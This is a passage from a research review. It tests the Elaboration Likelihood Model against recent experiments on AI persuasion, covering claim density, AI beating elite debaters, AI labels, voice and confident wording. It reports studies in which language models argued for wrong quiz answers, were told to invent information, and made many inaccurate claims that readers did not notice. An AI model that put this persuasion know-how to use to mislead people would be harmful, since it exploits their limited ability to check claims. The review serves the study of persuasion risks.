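The Many Labs researchers then took the unusual step of testing their critics' procedure themselves. In *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017) ran Luttrell, Petty and Xu's study at nine sites with 1,219 participants. Under the revised procedure, need for cognition did make argument quality matter more, and the result was very unlikely to be chance. But the effect was small, with an f² (explained variation divided by unexplained variation) of 0.025. The 17% from 1983 corresponds to an f² of about 0.20, eight times as large. Some of this shrinkage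 is expected, because comparing only the top and bottom thirds of a scale exaggerates an effect.

So the interaction is probably real, but much smaller than the original experiment suggested. It is still unclear why the 2016 test did not detect it. In 2017, Ebersole and colleagues could not confirm that the revised procedure worked better than their own (p = 0.135), but this doesn't show that the two work equally well. They recommend using the revised procedure with large samples in future research. Both teams studied a personality trait rather than involvement, so the 1981 examination experiment could be more or less reliable than the 1983 result.

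### What makes an argument strong?

O'Keefe objected that strong arguments persuade careful readers more or less by definition. According to *A Normative And Empirical Approach*, he compared the finding to a discovery that bachelors are unmarried. His remedy was to find an independent account of argument quality and use it to analyse Petty and Cacioppo's materials.

Johnson and Eagly asked undergraduates who had not taken part in the original studies to rate how hard each argument would be to refute, instead of asking them to list their thoughts about it. The ratings agreed with the researchers' labels for argument strength. They also predicted when involvement would help a message and when it would hurt, but only in the Ohio State studies. This answers the charge that the labels are empty, but it doesn't explain what the strong arguments have in common.

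In *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, Areni and Lutz argue that the classic materials mix two properties. Valence is how desirable the promised consequence is, and strength is how well the argument shows that the consequence will follow. "The exam will raise your starting salary" promises something most students want, whether or not any evidence supports it. In *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken varied valence, strength and involvement separately and found that arguments for more desirable consequences were more persuasive.

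This weakens the usual reading of the classic experiments. If their strong messages worked by promising better things, the involved students may have been responding to attractive promises without checking the evidence much. Someone skimming can also notice a promise of higher pay. Anyone comparing AI-written arguments therefore needs to know whether the "strong" ones offered better evidence or only promised better outcomes.

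### One route or two?

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) rejected the division into two routes. In their unimodel, cues and arguments are both evidence from which people draw conclusions. "An expert says so" supports a conclusion if people believe that experts are usually right, just as a statistic supports it if they believe the statistic is relevant. Evidence varies in how much effort it takes to process. They argued that earlier experiments had confounded the type of information with its length and difficulty, because the cues were usually short and simple while the arguments were long.

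This criticism applies to the examination experiment, in which students read a brief description of the source but had to listen to eight arguments. Uninvolved students may have relied on the source because it was easy to use, and they might have relied on a one-line argument just as readily. The experiment by Moons and colleagues gives this some support, because its uninvolved students readily told strong arguments from weak ones when they rated short arguments one at a time.

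Defenders of the Elaboration Likelihood Model can answer that its routes describe how a person processes information of any kind. Weighing a doctor's qualifications as evidence would then count as elaboration, while agreeing because doctors are usually right would not. This is a fair defense of the theory, but not of the experiments. When a study compares a three-word label with a page of reasons, we can't tell whether people are responding to the source or to the brevity.

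### Were people really thinking?

Researchers usually infer how much participants thought about a message, and how favourably, from a list of thoughts that participants write down afterwards. Johnson and Eagly note that in several studies these thoughts changed along with attitudes as the model predicts, with involvement making thoughts about strong arguments more favourable and thoughts about weak ones less so. But a favourable list may be a result of persuasion rather than its cause, since someone who agreed because the speaker was famous can also write down reasons for agreeing when an experimenter asks.

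A better method is to change people's ability to think and measure the effect on persuasion, as the early distraction experiments did. *Non-thoughtful persuasion is a matter of time*, a preprint reporting three studies, takes this approach. In the first study, a simulated jury trial, some participants had to do a demanding mental task. Longer exposure to the message persuaded these participants more than shorter exposure did, but the length made no difference for the others. The second and third studies, on attitudes to sleep, found the same pattern only when the source was an expert. The better explanation is that exposure and expertise worked without much scrutiny. If busy people had simply needed more time to follow the arguments, extra time should have helped the non-expert too.

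Eye-tracking is another way to avoid relying on self-reports. Short, Crutzen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Interplay Between Message Format, Need for Cognition and Personal Relevance*, randomly assigned 50 adults to one of two sets of slides promoting exercise. One set was factual and detailed, designed for the central route, and the other used pictures and a story, designed for the peripheral route. The researchers expected people to look longer at the slides, and be more persuaded by them, if the format suited their need for cognition. They found no interaction between format and need for cognition on any outcome.

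This is weak evidence against the model. The sample was large enough to detect only very large effects, because the sample size calculation assumed that a suitable format would increase viewing time by one to two standard deviations. The trial also included no weak arguments, so it could not show whether participants distinguished strong arguments from weak ones. Nor does longer viewing time show that participants evaluated what was on a slide.

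### Which parts can be relied on for interpreting AI results?

Better arguments probably persuade more on average, even in an audience with mixed motives. In *Many Labs 3*, the better arguments scored about 0.37 standard deviations higher, though the students were rating the arguments and not the proposed exam. So a finding that ordinary people respond to the content of an AI-written message does not by itself contradict the model.

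It is also reasonable to expect argument quality to matter more to people with something practical at stake, at least on unfamiliar issues. The size of the difference is very uncertain, since it was 0.13 standard deviations in one group of studies in the 1989 meta-analysis and 1.14 in the other. There is no good reason to plan an AI study around the larger figure. On issues tied to people's values, the better guess is that those who care most will change their views least, even when the arguments are good.

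Inferring the route from a result is much less reliable. Even if researchers vary arguments and cues separately, they cannot identify the route when the arguments are also longer and harder to understand than the cues. A list of participants' favourable thoughts does not show conclusively which route they took either.

Testing claims about need for cognition requires large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction as big as the one in the 2017 follow-up, a study needs about 315 people, or about 1,300 if the true effect is at the bottom of the follow-up's confidence interval. If an AI experiment with 100 participants finds no difference between people who like thinking and people who don't, the result is almost no evidence for or against the model.

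## Do people weigh AI arguments or respond to their quantity?

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) report the most direct test of the Elaboration Likelihood Model with AI-written messages. They examined whether AI persuades people better when it gets them to engage with its arguments. In May 2024 they ran two online experiments with American adults, one on immigration (1,862 participants) and one on how schools should handle controversial social and political topics (1,819). GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the persuasive text, which argued against the participant's existing view.

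The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four treatments, or to a control message or chat about board games. One group read a single generic message. A second read a single message that GPT-4 had microtargeted to their age, religion, party and other details. A third had to complete a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case. A fourth had a six-turn "motivational interview", a technique from counselling. GPT-4 asked this group questions meant to help them find their own reasons to change their minds, and introduced no arguments of its own.

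The generic message, the microtargeted message and the argument worked about equally well, although Argyle and colleagues had expected persuasion to increase in that order and to be highest for the interview. Most effects were between 2.5 and 4 percentage points. The interview was often the weakest treatment and had no reliable effect on attitudes about immigration.

Argyle and colleagues suggest that the theories behind their expectations "may be in need of replacement or at least revision". But they warn against reading too much into the result, because chatting is only one way to increase elaboration, their conversations were short, and people in a survey experiment may have little motivation of their own. Repeated conversations might fit the model better.

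The caution about chatting is the most important, because the study did not separately measure how much people thought about the arguments. Someone who types six replies is making an effort, but perhaps only to work out what to type. The people who read a single message had just answered three questions about the same policy, so they may have read it quite carefully. If so, the conversations did not add much elaboration.

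The prediction also may not follow from the Elaboration Likelihood Model, which holds that more thinking should make strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so. People with firm views may also use the extra thought to come up with objections. Argyle and colleagues asked GPT-4 for strong arguments but did not compare them with weak ones. The average effects could therefore be similar even if thinking made some people more favourable and others less so. The result is good evidence against the popular idea that engaging people makes them easier to persuade, but weaker evidence against the model.

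### Why did conversation work better in a larger study?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with a total of 76,977 UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025 and found a clear advantage for conversation.

Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models, and then rated their agreement again. Across the experiments, the chatbots argued for 707 positions. The researchers gave each chatbot one of eight instructions on how to persuade, such as telling stories or providing facts. Participants could leave after two turns and had to stop after ten. On average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes.

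Some participants instead read a static message, a 200-word text that they could not answer. A message from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, moved attitudes by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them by 2.94 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved attitudes by 6.9 points and conversation added 3.60. Hackenburg and colleagues report these gains as 41% and 52%. (The first figure looks slightly low, since 2.94 is 48% of 6.1.)

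The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Most effects in the study by Argyle and colleagues were 2.5 to 4 points, so a gain of 41% to 52% would add only about 1 to 2 points. Argyle and colleagues calculate that they could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points, so they could have missed such a gain.

The amount of information probably matters too. A seven-turn conversation can include many more facts than a 200-word message. Argyle and colleagues, by contrast, found that summaries of each text's core argument overlapped heavily across their treatments. Their motivational interview, which offered no new arguments, did worst. Conversation may therefore persuade mainly by giving people more information, but neither study compared a conversation with a static message containing the same facts.

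Other differences are harder to assess. Argyle and colleagues used two of the most divisive topics in American politics, and their questions covered a policy area, such as immigration levels and border spending. Hackenburg and colleagues asked about the position the chatbot had just defended, which probably picks up larger shifts. Their participants could also leave early, while Argyle and colleagues' participants had to finish all six turns. GPT-4's instructions to argue against people's existing views do not explain its smaller effects, because Hackenburg and colleagues found larger shifts among people who initially disagreed (15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 for everyone).

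### Do more facts make a chatbot more persuasive?

Claim density is the number of fact-checkable claims in a message or conversation, whether or not they are true. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the claims in more than 91,000 conversations, and its counts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

Chatbots told to use facts and evidence moved attitudes by 10.6 points, while those told only to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3. Some instructions based on psychological techniques did worse than the basic one, including moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. In a wider analysis, claim density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effects between all the experimental conditions, and 75% among models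 their developers had already trained for general use.

The figure of 0.30 points per claim doesn't measure the effect of adding a claim to a message, as another result from the same project shows. The researchers trained a system to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, and had two open models send that reply each time. This increased persuasion by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain, so most of the gain must have come from something else about the chosen replies.

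Facts seem to make AI more persuasive in some settings. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (Argyle, 2025) describes election experiments by Lin and colleagues in which chatbots became substantially less persuasive when researchers told them not to use factual claims. Tests that instead asked for more facts have given mixed results.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, reused the information instruction from the British study word for word. It made no overall difference in their first experiment, which had 12,988 participants. On immigration, chatbots with the instruction raised the share of people supporting a policy by 19.6 percentage points, compared with 21.0 without it. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.9 and 13.3. With GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, the instruction reduced the average effect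 from 17.1 to 12.7 points.

This counts against the advice to tell a chatbot to use more information. It counts less against the idea that claim density persuades, because an instruction to use facts may not produce many more of them. The chatbots in this experiment wrote a median of 614 words over seven turns, or roughly 90 words a turn, which left limited room for extra claims.

### What happened when AI had to write at human speed?

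In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested claim density by comparing AI with people who had strong reasons to persuade well. The four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Three of the experiments measured attitudes to ten British policy positions. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

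The human persuaders included 132 members of the public, 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for cash prizes of up to £1,000. AI was still 4.6 points more persuasive than the debaters in the pooled results, and 5.9 points more persuasive than professional canvassers from a fundraising firm. In the first two experiments, none of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the AI average.

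The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them. They also added a constrained AI, which had to write replies about as long as a debater's and take about as long to send them. The table compares the four conditions. Its last column uses the AI results from each condition's own experiment, so the gap for uncoached debaters is larger than the pooled figure.

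| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds before reply | Claims per conversation | Persuasion compared with unconstrained AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | about 3 | −6.0 points |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | about 5 | −4.1 points |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 | about 12 | −4.2 points |
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | less than 1 | about 37 | 0 |

The claim counts for debaters come from the finding that coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%. Coaching did not reliably make the debaters more persuasive. The constraint, however, removed AI's entire advantage over them, even though constrained conversations had almost as many turns as unconstrained ones.

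Hackenburg and colleagues see the number of claims as a likely reason for AI's advantage. Across 13 human and AI conditions, average persuasion rose with claim density, which accounted for 89% of the variation between the conditions' average effects (R² = 0.89). When the researchers included both claims and words in one analysis, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words. After they adjusted for claim density, the difference between human and AI persuaders was small and not statistically reliable.

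The high R² of 0.89 describes 13 averages, so it does not mean that claim density predicts 89% of the differences in how individuals respond. AI also differed from the human persuaders in speed and reply length, which would tend to correlate with the same averages.

The tie between constrained AI and the coached debaters is also hard to explain by the number of claims alone. The researchers measured claims on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts as the same increase. Unconstrained AI made about three times as many claims as constrained AI and was 4.2 points more persuasive. Constrained AI made about 2.6 times as many claims as the coached debaters, so it should have been about 3.6 points more persuasive than they were, but the difference was 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Perhaps the debaters chose better claims, or perhaps length and speed affect persuasion separately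 from the number of claims.

The constraint also changed how much time people had to think. At 294 words a reply, an unconstrained conversation of 6.5 turns contained about 1,900 words from the AI, which would take roughly eight minutes to read at an ordinary pace. A constrained conversation contained about 350 words and ten minutes of waiting, so people had fewer claims to consider and much more time to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to evaluate them. According to the Elaboration Likelihood Model, having less opportunity to evaluate a message could by itself change how persuasive it is.

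### Does missing a false claim mean that people were not thinking?

People in the 2026 experiments were very poor at noticing inaccurate claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.05 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' belief that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was also as closely related to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones.

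The number of accurate claims predicted average persuasion less well than the total number of claims (R² of 0.75 versus 0.89). This suggests that false claims contribute to persuasion, though with 13 conditions the difference is not strong evidence by itself.

The 2025 experiments support a similar conclusion. Their fact-checking system rated 81% of AI claims as more accurate than not, but the figure fell when models were told to supply information. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under that instruction and 78% under the others. When the researchers told another model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate and its conversations no more persuasive. Inaccuracy therefore looks more like a by-product of making many claims than a source of extra persuasive power.

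Someone can think hard about a false statistic and still believe it, so missing a false claim does not show that a person used the peripheral route. Suppose a chatbot says that a policy cut hospital waiting times by 18% in Denmark, but the figure is invented. A reader can ask whether Denmark is comparable, whether 18% is a lot and whether the policy was the cause, and still be unable to tell that the figure is false. Elaboration relies on what a person already knows, and few people know enough about Danish waiting times to spot the error.

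A better test would use flaws that readers can find in the text. If a chatbot argues that bus fares should be lower because buses are red, a reader needs no outside facts to see the problem. People who weigh arguments should find that message less persuasive, while people who respond to the amount of material may not.

### Three ways in which more claims could persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues leave open three explanations for the link between the number of claims and persuasion. Each claim might strengthen the case. More claims might raise the chance that a person meets one they find convincing. Or people might treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

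If adding claims persuades people because they evaluate each one, the persuasion works through the central route. Extra strong claims should then persuade people more, while extra weak claims should have little effect or even make them less persuaded. Argument strength should make the most difference among people who care about the issue. Later claims may still add less than earlier ones, because a chatbot may use its best material first and then repeat itself.

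The idea that people need only one claim that fits also implies some attention to content. It has a simple mathematical form. If each claim independently has a probability p of convincing a particular reader, the probability that at least one of n claims does so is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p, each claim's chance of success, is 0.09. The chance of at least one success is then about 68% with 12 claims and about 97% with 37, a ratio of 1.43. Unconstrained AI moved attitudes by about 13.9 points and constrained AI by about 9.7, also a ratio of 1.43. This match isn't evidence for the explanation, because p was chosen to produce it and other curves could pass through the same two points. But it shows that tripling the number of claims could increase persuasion by much less than a factor of three even if people respond only to content.

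This explanation would fit a persuader that cannot tell what its audience wants. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, found that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, could persuade people without showing that it could work out what they wanted. The task was to get someone to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing selected facts. When the target was a strictly rational program whose knowledge and preferences were hidden, o3 did no better than chance. With human targets, it outperformed human persuaders, but the difference was significant only when it could see what the targets knew and valued. A persuader might succeed without choosing its claims well by offering many of them, but Moore and colleagues did not test whether the number of claims explained o3's success. The small gains from personalisation count against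 this explanation, unless language models are bad at choosing the claim that fits.

If the number of claims acts as a cue, the claims persuade through the peripheral route. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends clear and substantial arguments for experts and "volume and repetition for the disengaged". It credits this approach to Chaiken and colleagues, but in Chaiken's 1980 experiment, extra arguments made no significant difference to uninvolved readers.

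A cue could matter even in conversations that lasted a median of 14 minutes, because elaboration requires ability as well as motivation. A typical conversation contained about 37 claims, or one roughly every 23 seconds, and participants also had to write replies. Even people who wanted to examine every claim could not have done so. Length could also have served as the cue. That would explain why coached debaters and constrained AI tied, because their replies were about equally long regardless of how many claims they contained.

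The participants' ratings do not show whether people weighed the AI's arguments or responded to their quantity. Constraining the AI lowered ratings of its argument strength and of how much people had learned by about 11.8 points each on a 0 to 100 scale. Ratings of feeling understood and enjoying the conversation fell by only 6 or 7 points. Hackenburg and colleagues reasonably take this as support for the role of information, but people who use quantity as a cue would also say that the longer case had stronger arguments.

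### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To find out whether quantity works as a cue, researchers need to vary the number of claims, their quality and the reader's involvement independently. Petty and Cacioppo did this in 1984 with a message about university exams. A similar study of AI text should be much larger and use a public policy that few people know about.

In this design, each participant would read a static message with 3 or 12 claims, either all strong or all weak. Beforehand, a pilot group told to think carefully would sort the claims by strength. The strong and weak claims should describe equally desirable results, so that better reasoning isn't confused with more attractive outcomes. The researchers would tell half the participants that the policy may apply in their own town next year, and the other half that it may apply in a distant region in ten years. Neutral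 background text would make all the messages the same length.

The table gives the predicted effect of moving from 3 claims to 12.

| Explanation | Uninvolved readers, strong claims | Uninvolved readers, weak claims | Involved readers, strong claims | Involved readers, weak claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People weigh each claim | Small rise | Little change | Large rise | Fall |
| People need one claim that fits | Small rise | Little change | Rise that levels off | Little change |
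| Number is a cue | Rise | Equal rise | Little change | Little change |

The Elaboration Likelihood Model predicts that uninvolved readers treat the number of arguments as a cue, while involved readers weigh each argument. If adding weak arguments did not make a message more persuasive to uninvolved readers, that would count against the model. If the added arguments persuaded involved readers as much as uninvolved ones, the number of arguments would matter, but involvement would not have the effect the model predicts.

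Suppose 12 claims move uninvolved readers 3 points more than 3 claims do, whether the claims are strong or weak. Among involved readers, suppose the extra claims add 3 points if they are strong and subtract 3 if they are weak. Claim strength then changes the effect of the extra claims by 6 points among involved readers and by 0 among uninvolved readers. The experiment has to detect this 6-point difference between the groups.

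With eight equal groups, the standard error of that difference is 8σ/√N, where N is the total sample and σ is the standard deviation of attitudes after adjusting for people's initial views. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% threshold, it must be about 2.8 standard errors. If σ is 15 points:

N = (2.8 × 8 × 15 / 6)² ≈ 3,136

That is about 392 people in each group. The same sample also gives an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point benefit from extra weak claims among uninvolved readers. A sample this large is clearly feasible, since Hackenburg and colleagues recruited more than twice as many people for their 2026 experiments.

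The design would still not clearly show whether people weigh every claim or need only one that addresses their main concern. To find out, researchers could ask participants a week earlier what matters most to them in policies of this kind, such as cost, fairness or safety, and then draw each participant's claims at random from a large pool that covers all these concerns. Among people whose message already includes a strong claim about their main concern, more strong claims should keep increasing persuasion if people weigh every claim, but should hardly matter if one fitting claim is enough.

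A static message is the better place to start because participants in a conversation affect how many claims they receive. Someone who asks more questions gets more answers, and may also have already been more open to persuasion. Once researchers know how people respond to static messages, they could repeat the test in conversation and vary the delay between replies.

### Does logical text mean that people use the central route?

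In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) examined the persuasive techniques in ordinary chatbot answers. They took questions from four Reddit forums covering marketing, politics, mental health and explanations of everyday topics. They simulated 6,000 conversations with five language models, with a language model also playing the user, and compared the chatbot replies with popular human comments on the same posts. One of the five models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, also labelled the techniques in the replies and comments.

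Chatbots that had not been told to persuade used appeals to logic in 68.9% of their replies, compared with 22.6% of the human comments. They also used statistics and other evidence more often. Human commenters relied more on negative emotion and on stories from people without special expertise. The pattern depended on the subject, and in mental health conversations the chatbots used encouragement most often.

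Poungpeth and colleagues link this contrast to the Elaboration Likelihood Model, placing the chatbots' persuasion mostly on the central route and the humans' closer to the peripheral one. The data cannot support that conclusion, because the route depends on the reader and no human participant in the study read the chatbots' replies.

In one of their own examples, a user describes depression, and the chatbot answers that more than 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode. A reader could use the figure as evidence of how common the illness is, take comfort from belonging to a large group, or conclude that the chatbot is well informed. Only the first clearly involves weighing the information, and the text alone doesn't show which response a reader had.

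Fact-checkers can measure claim density by counting the claims in a conversation, but the count also does not show whether anyone evaluated them. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) mention the Elaboration Likelihood Model as one of several theories in which substantive information can be especially persuasive. This holds for readers who examine the information, but the experiments did not establish how many people did.

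Text analysis is more useful for finding features that might affect how much people think. When Poungpeth and colleagues told the chatbots to be persuasive, appeals to logic became more common, while invitations to reflect fell by 17.6 percentage points, to 3.7% of replies. Chatbots told to persuade may therefore offer more reasons but encourage people less to examine them. Researchers could test whether invitations to reflect affect how much people think by presenting the same claims with and without them, and checking whether the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments changes.

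## Do labels, warnings and surface cues change the effect of AI messages?

The Elaboration Likelihood Model predicts that cues such as a label, a voice or a confident tone will matter most to people who give a message little thought. Most experiments on AI messages have measured the average effect of these cues across all participants, so they can show whether a cue works but rarely which people it affects.

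### Does it matter whether readers know that AI wrote a text?

The European Union's AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated content. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested whether a label makes such content less persuasive. In July 2024 they showed 1,601 Americans a message of about 100 words on one of four little-discussed issues, such as whether colleges should pay their athletes salaries. GPT-4o wrote the messages, and the researchers corrected its factual errors. Participants were randomly assigned to be told that the author was an expert AI model, that the author was a human policy expert, or nothing about the author.

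Support for the message's position, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by 9.44 points with the AI label, 10.73 with the human label and 9.35 with no label. After adjustment for people's initial views, support was 0.1 points higher with the AI label than with no label (95% confidence interval for the difference −1.7 to 2.0) and 1.0 point lower than with the human label (−2.9 to 0.8). The labels also had no clear effect on how accurate people thought the message was or how willing they were to share it. The comparison between the AI label and no label is more useful for policy, because a labelling law would mostly replace unlabelled AI text with labelled AI text, and it shows almost no effect. The interval for the comparison with the human label includes a reduction in support of nearly 3 points.

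According to the published paper, 92% of the participants who saw a label believed it. The questionnaire in the study's 2025 preprint shows that this figure includes people who had not wondered who the author was until the researchers asked. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded everyone who was not counted as believing their label, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.8 points (−3.7 to 0.1), which is still compatible with no difference.

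The study did not measure involvement, so it can't show whether labels matter more to people with no stake in an issue. Participants did report how much they knew about the issue, but their answers made no difference to the labels' effect. However, knowledge mainly affects the ability to evaluate a message, and someone who knows little about drug imports can still care a great deal about the price of medicine. Age was the only characteristic that seemed to matter. Among older participants, the AI label did 3.1 points worse than the human label.

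Two features of the design make it a weak test of the model's prediction about labels. Participants had to tick a box saying they had read the message carefully, which probably made them more attentive than someone scrolling past it. The messages also contained other source cues, because the researchers had told GPT-4o to cite two expert sources and quote an expert. The message against geoengineering, for example, quotes "a renowned climate scientist". A participant who relied entirely on source cues could trust that scientist and ignore the label.

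Other experiments have found that AI labels make messages less persuasive. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a research survey, describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named AI as the author, especially compared with a human expert. Gallegos and colleagues point out, however, that judging an argument persuasive and changing one's mind do not always go together. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports that in studies by Ji and Zhang, an AI label made messages correcting health misinformation less persuasive, but strong arguments partly offset the effect. This is roughly what the Elaboration Likelihood Model would predict if strong arguments gave readers something other than the label to go by.

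Labels have a clearer effect on images than on text. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This is probably because a photograph is evidence of a flood only if someone took it there. A label saying that AI made the picture removes that evidence, so a careful viewer has good reason to respond to it. By contrast, the truth of a statistic about college sports revenue doesn't depend on who wrote the sentence.

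### Emails "edited by ChatGPT"

Karabelnicoff and Madsen (2025), in *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?*, varied the reliability of an email's sender, the strength of the argument and whether the email was labelled as edited by ChatGPT. They recruited 308 professionals in the UK, the US and Canada and analysed the answers of 232, after excluding people who did not finish, failed attention checks or started out completely certain. Each participant read four email exchanges in which one employee of a fictional London marketing agency advised another. The adviser was either helpful and knowledgeable or neither, and supported the advice with either data or personal opinion. For half the participants, the emails ended with "(Edited by ChatGPT)", although people had written all of them.

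Before and after reading the exchange, participants estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the employee was to follow the advice. A reliable sender raised the estimate by about 21 points more than an unreliable one, and a strong argument raised it by about 19 points more than a weak one. The ChatGPT label lowered it by about 7 points, but did not noticeably change the effect of sender reliability or argument strength. Among people who saw the label, those with a more favourable view of AI gave higher estimates.

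The label had an effect here, but the participants were predicting how someone else would react. They may have expected other people to distrust ChatGPT more than they did themselves. The label also suggested that a colleague had let a machine help with personal advice, whereas the label in the policy study described an unknown author as an expert.

Karabelnicoff and Madsen compared the answers with a Bayesian model, which specifies how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. In its simplest form, the rule is:

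odds after the message = odds before × (chance of the message if the claim is true ÷ chance of the message if it is false)

Suppose a person thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true. If a message is three times as likely to be sent when the claim is true as when it is false, the person should move to 75%. An unreliable colleague might send the same message almost regardless of the truth. If the message is then only 1.2 times as likely when the claim is true, the person should move to about 55%. The fuller version, which combined reliability and argument strength, fitted participants' answers well both with and without the label (R² of about 0.86 in each case).

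On the Bayesian account, considering the source is part of evaluating the evidence. The Elaboration Likelihood Model also allows a source to serve as an argument, so both theories can explain a large effect of the sender on careful readers. They would be easier to tell apart if the experiment had varied how much the advice mattered to participants. The Elaboration Likelihood Model predicts that the more the advice matters, the less the sender's reliability counts relative to the argument, while the simple Bayesian rule gives no reason to expect this change.

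### Does an AI caller's voice matter?

AI lets researchers change a speaker's voice while keeping the instructions the same, whereas voice and content are hard to separate in ordinary conversation. *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* (Dolan, 2026) describes a *PNAS* study that did this, by the political scientist Ethan Busby and colleagues. In May and June 2025, they recruited about 4,300 US adults, who spoke by phone with an AI agent that had either a male-sounding or a female-sounding voice. The agent tried to change their views on government spending on either national defence or aid to the poor. Before the call, participants answered three questions about each kind of spending, which the researchers combined into an attitude score.

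The voice made no meaningful difference to persuasion overall. Women who took the calls were more open to changing their minds than men were, and people changed their views more on defence than on aid to the poor.

*The Sound of Persuasion*, the research group's own summary, adds that female voices were less persuasive when they argued for positions that conflict with stereotypes about women, while male voices had no corresponding disadvantage. If this result holds up, the cue is the match between the voice and the position, and choosing voices at random would hide much of its effect. A campaign could instead choose the voice that suits each issue.

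The result provides little evidence about inattentive audiences, because people have to listen to hold a phone conversation. It also concerns only the gender of the voice. An AI voice could carry many other cues, such as a regional accent or a resemblance to someone the listener knows.

### Does AI persuade by sounding certain?

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found some evidence of such an effect. In the first study, 888 people answered ten two-choice quiz questions and earned money for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone. Others chatted about each question with either the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned money for persuading them. The persuader argued for an assigned answer, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

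Quiz takers chose the answer their persuader was assigned to argue for 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% when it was a human. Claude's advantage was larger when the assigned answer was wrong (45.7% against 35.4%) than when it was right (88.6% against 85.1%).

The researchers then looked for features of Claude's writing that might explain the difference. Claude used more "maximizers" (words such as "completely" and "totally"), and quiz takers complied more with persuaders who used them often. In an analysis that included five text features, maximizers accounted for about 1.4 points (0.7 to 2.7) of Claude's advantage, somewhat less than a fifth. Word count had no reliable effect of its own in that analysis, although Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans about 14.

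An effect of confident language would fit the Elaboration Likelihood Model in this setting. The quiz takers were paid for correct answers, so they were motivated to judge the argument, but they were not allowed to search the web and had little ability to judge it when they did not know the answer.

But Liu and colleagues did not vary certainty experimentally, and they warn that maximizers may be a proxy for some other feature of AI text. A second language model, DeepSeek v3, used even more maximizers than Claude but was not significantly more persuasive than humans overall. The later experiments on British policy issues also count against certainty as a general explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI systems used fewer maximizers than the human persuaders, and adjusting for these words did not reduce AI's advantage. A direct test would compare the same claims worded confidently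 and tentatively.

Claude also lost influence as the quiz went on. It started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, and its compliance rate then fell about a point with each question. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. Quiz takers who had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it complied less often afterwards (60.5%, compared with 72.6%). The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. People seem to have noticed that Claude could mislead them and become more careful, or simply less trusting.

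### Repetition and apparent agreement

The illusory truth effect is people's tendency to rate familiar statements as truer. *Older Americans are more vulnerable to prior exposure effects in news evaluation* measured this effect with real political headlines from the 2018 US midterm campaign. In three surveys, 8,730 people rated the accuracy of eight headlines on a scale from 1 to 4. About two weeks later, they rated sixteen headlines, including the original eight.

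One earlier exposure slightly raised the perceived accuracy of false headlines, from 2.04 to 2.09 among people aged 18 to 29 and from 1.83 to 1.98 among people aged 60 or over. In the older group, whether a headline suited the reader's party had about three times as large an effect as earlier exposure. Older people remained more sceptical of the false headlines than younger people, even after seeing them twice. The effect could grow with more exposures, but the surveys tested only one earlier exposure.

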